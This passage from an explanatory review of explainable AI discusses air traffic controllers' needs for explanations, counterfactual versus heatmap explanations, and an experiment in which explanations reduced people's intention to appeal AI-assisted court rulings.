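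All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for telling a supervisor why their choice was safe. Six wanted one to learn from the AI or to understand why it had treated two similar situations differently. When they already agreed with the AI, seven saw no need for an explanation, and the eighth wanted it only on request. Five found explanations unnecessary even when they doubted whether to trust the AI, and one of them said that distrust would make any explanation look suspect.

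The controllers tended to rank safety as the most important of the 11 purposes, and reports and communication with supervisors as the least important. So demand for explanations was strongest for work that could usually wait. For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button, a few keywords and highlighted aircraft on the radar screen. This fits EASA's advice to postpone explanations in time-critical situations.

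The eight interviews help explain why controllers in earlier trials, which Fennedy and colleagues review, preferred a version with no explanation at all. In another trial, controllers complained that the factors in SHAP and LIME charts had little relevance to their work. The interviews can't show whether a "Why?" button would improve safety, because there were only eight and they were about an imagined system.

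The operator can also save people's time by choosing which decisions to send them. Cohen and colleagues reanalysed the puzzle answers of the group that saw probabilities. When the AI's first choice was much more probable than its second, the researchers accepted it automatically; otherwise they kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, with no written explanation. They calculated this after the experiment, so a new trial would have to confirm the gain. The result suggests that a lender could compare the benefit of a better rule for referring cases to officers with the cost of writing better explanations.

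### What the affected person can do with an explanation

The refused applicant has a different task from the officer. She has to understand the decision, notice anything wrong with it and choose whether to contest it or change something before she applies again.

Researchers sometimes test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. In *GANterfactual*, people without medical training looked at 12 X-rays and guessed whether an AI would diagnose pneumonia. They did significantly better after seeing counterfactual images than after seeing LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps. Counterfactual images show how an X-ray would have to look for the AI's diagnosis to change. The heatmaps showed which areas influenced the AI's diagnosis, but not how much cloudiness it had detected in the lung.

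Bansal and colleagues warn that such tests can mislead researchers about which explanations improve decisions, because someone can predict a model well without knowing when it is wrong. But for an applicant who plans to apply again, predicting the model is close to what she needs. The result gives some support to the counterfactual in the European letter, although the experiment used images rather than loans.

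People may need to understand more than the model to contest its decisions. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people also need to know what a system is for and which norms and values guide its use. For instance, if the lender explains why it counts missed payments, the applicant can argue that the reason doesn't apply to one she missed while in hospital. This is a position paper and doesn't measure the effect of such explanations.

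An explanation can also make people less likely to contest a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing an AI-assisted court case. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. All ratings are out of seven.

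| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said explanations can help people feel that the court takes their concerns seriously.

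Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on which appeals are dropped. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. The court hears 500 appeals, 50 of them against wrong rulings. If explanations persuade a fifth of those people not to appeal, whether or not their rulings were wrong, the court hears 400 appeals and ten more wrong rulings stand. If explanations instead help people recognise errors, appeals against wrong rulings might rise to 80 while appeals against correct ones fall from 450 to 270. The court would then hear 350 appeals and could correct 30 more mistakes.

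These rates are invented, and an intention to appeal, measured on a seven-point scale, can't be converted into a number of appeals. ResponseSource reports no comparison between sound and unsound rulings, so its figures are compatible with either outcome. The clinicians' response to biased models is some reason to worry about the first outcome.

According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, contesting a court's decision can correct errors and also respects the dignity of the person who contests it. The Dublin experiment suggests that explanations can make people feel respected, which has value even for someone with no grounds for appeal. However, a plausible but unfaithful explanation might produce the same feeling, and it would then discourage an appeal by misleading the person.

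Before using a refusal letter, a lender could test whether it helps people find errors in their files. It could give volunteers sample files, some containing a planted error such as another person's missed payment, and ask which refusals they would contest and why. A good letter should raise the share of volunteers who find the planted errors. If it only reduces the total number of complaints, the lender shouldn't count that as a success.
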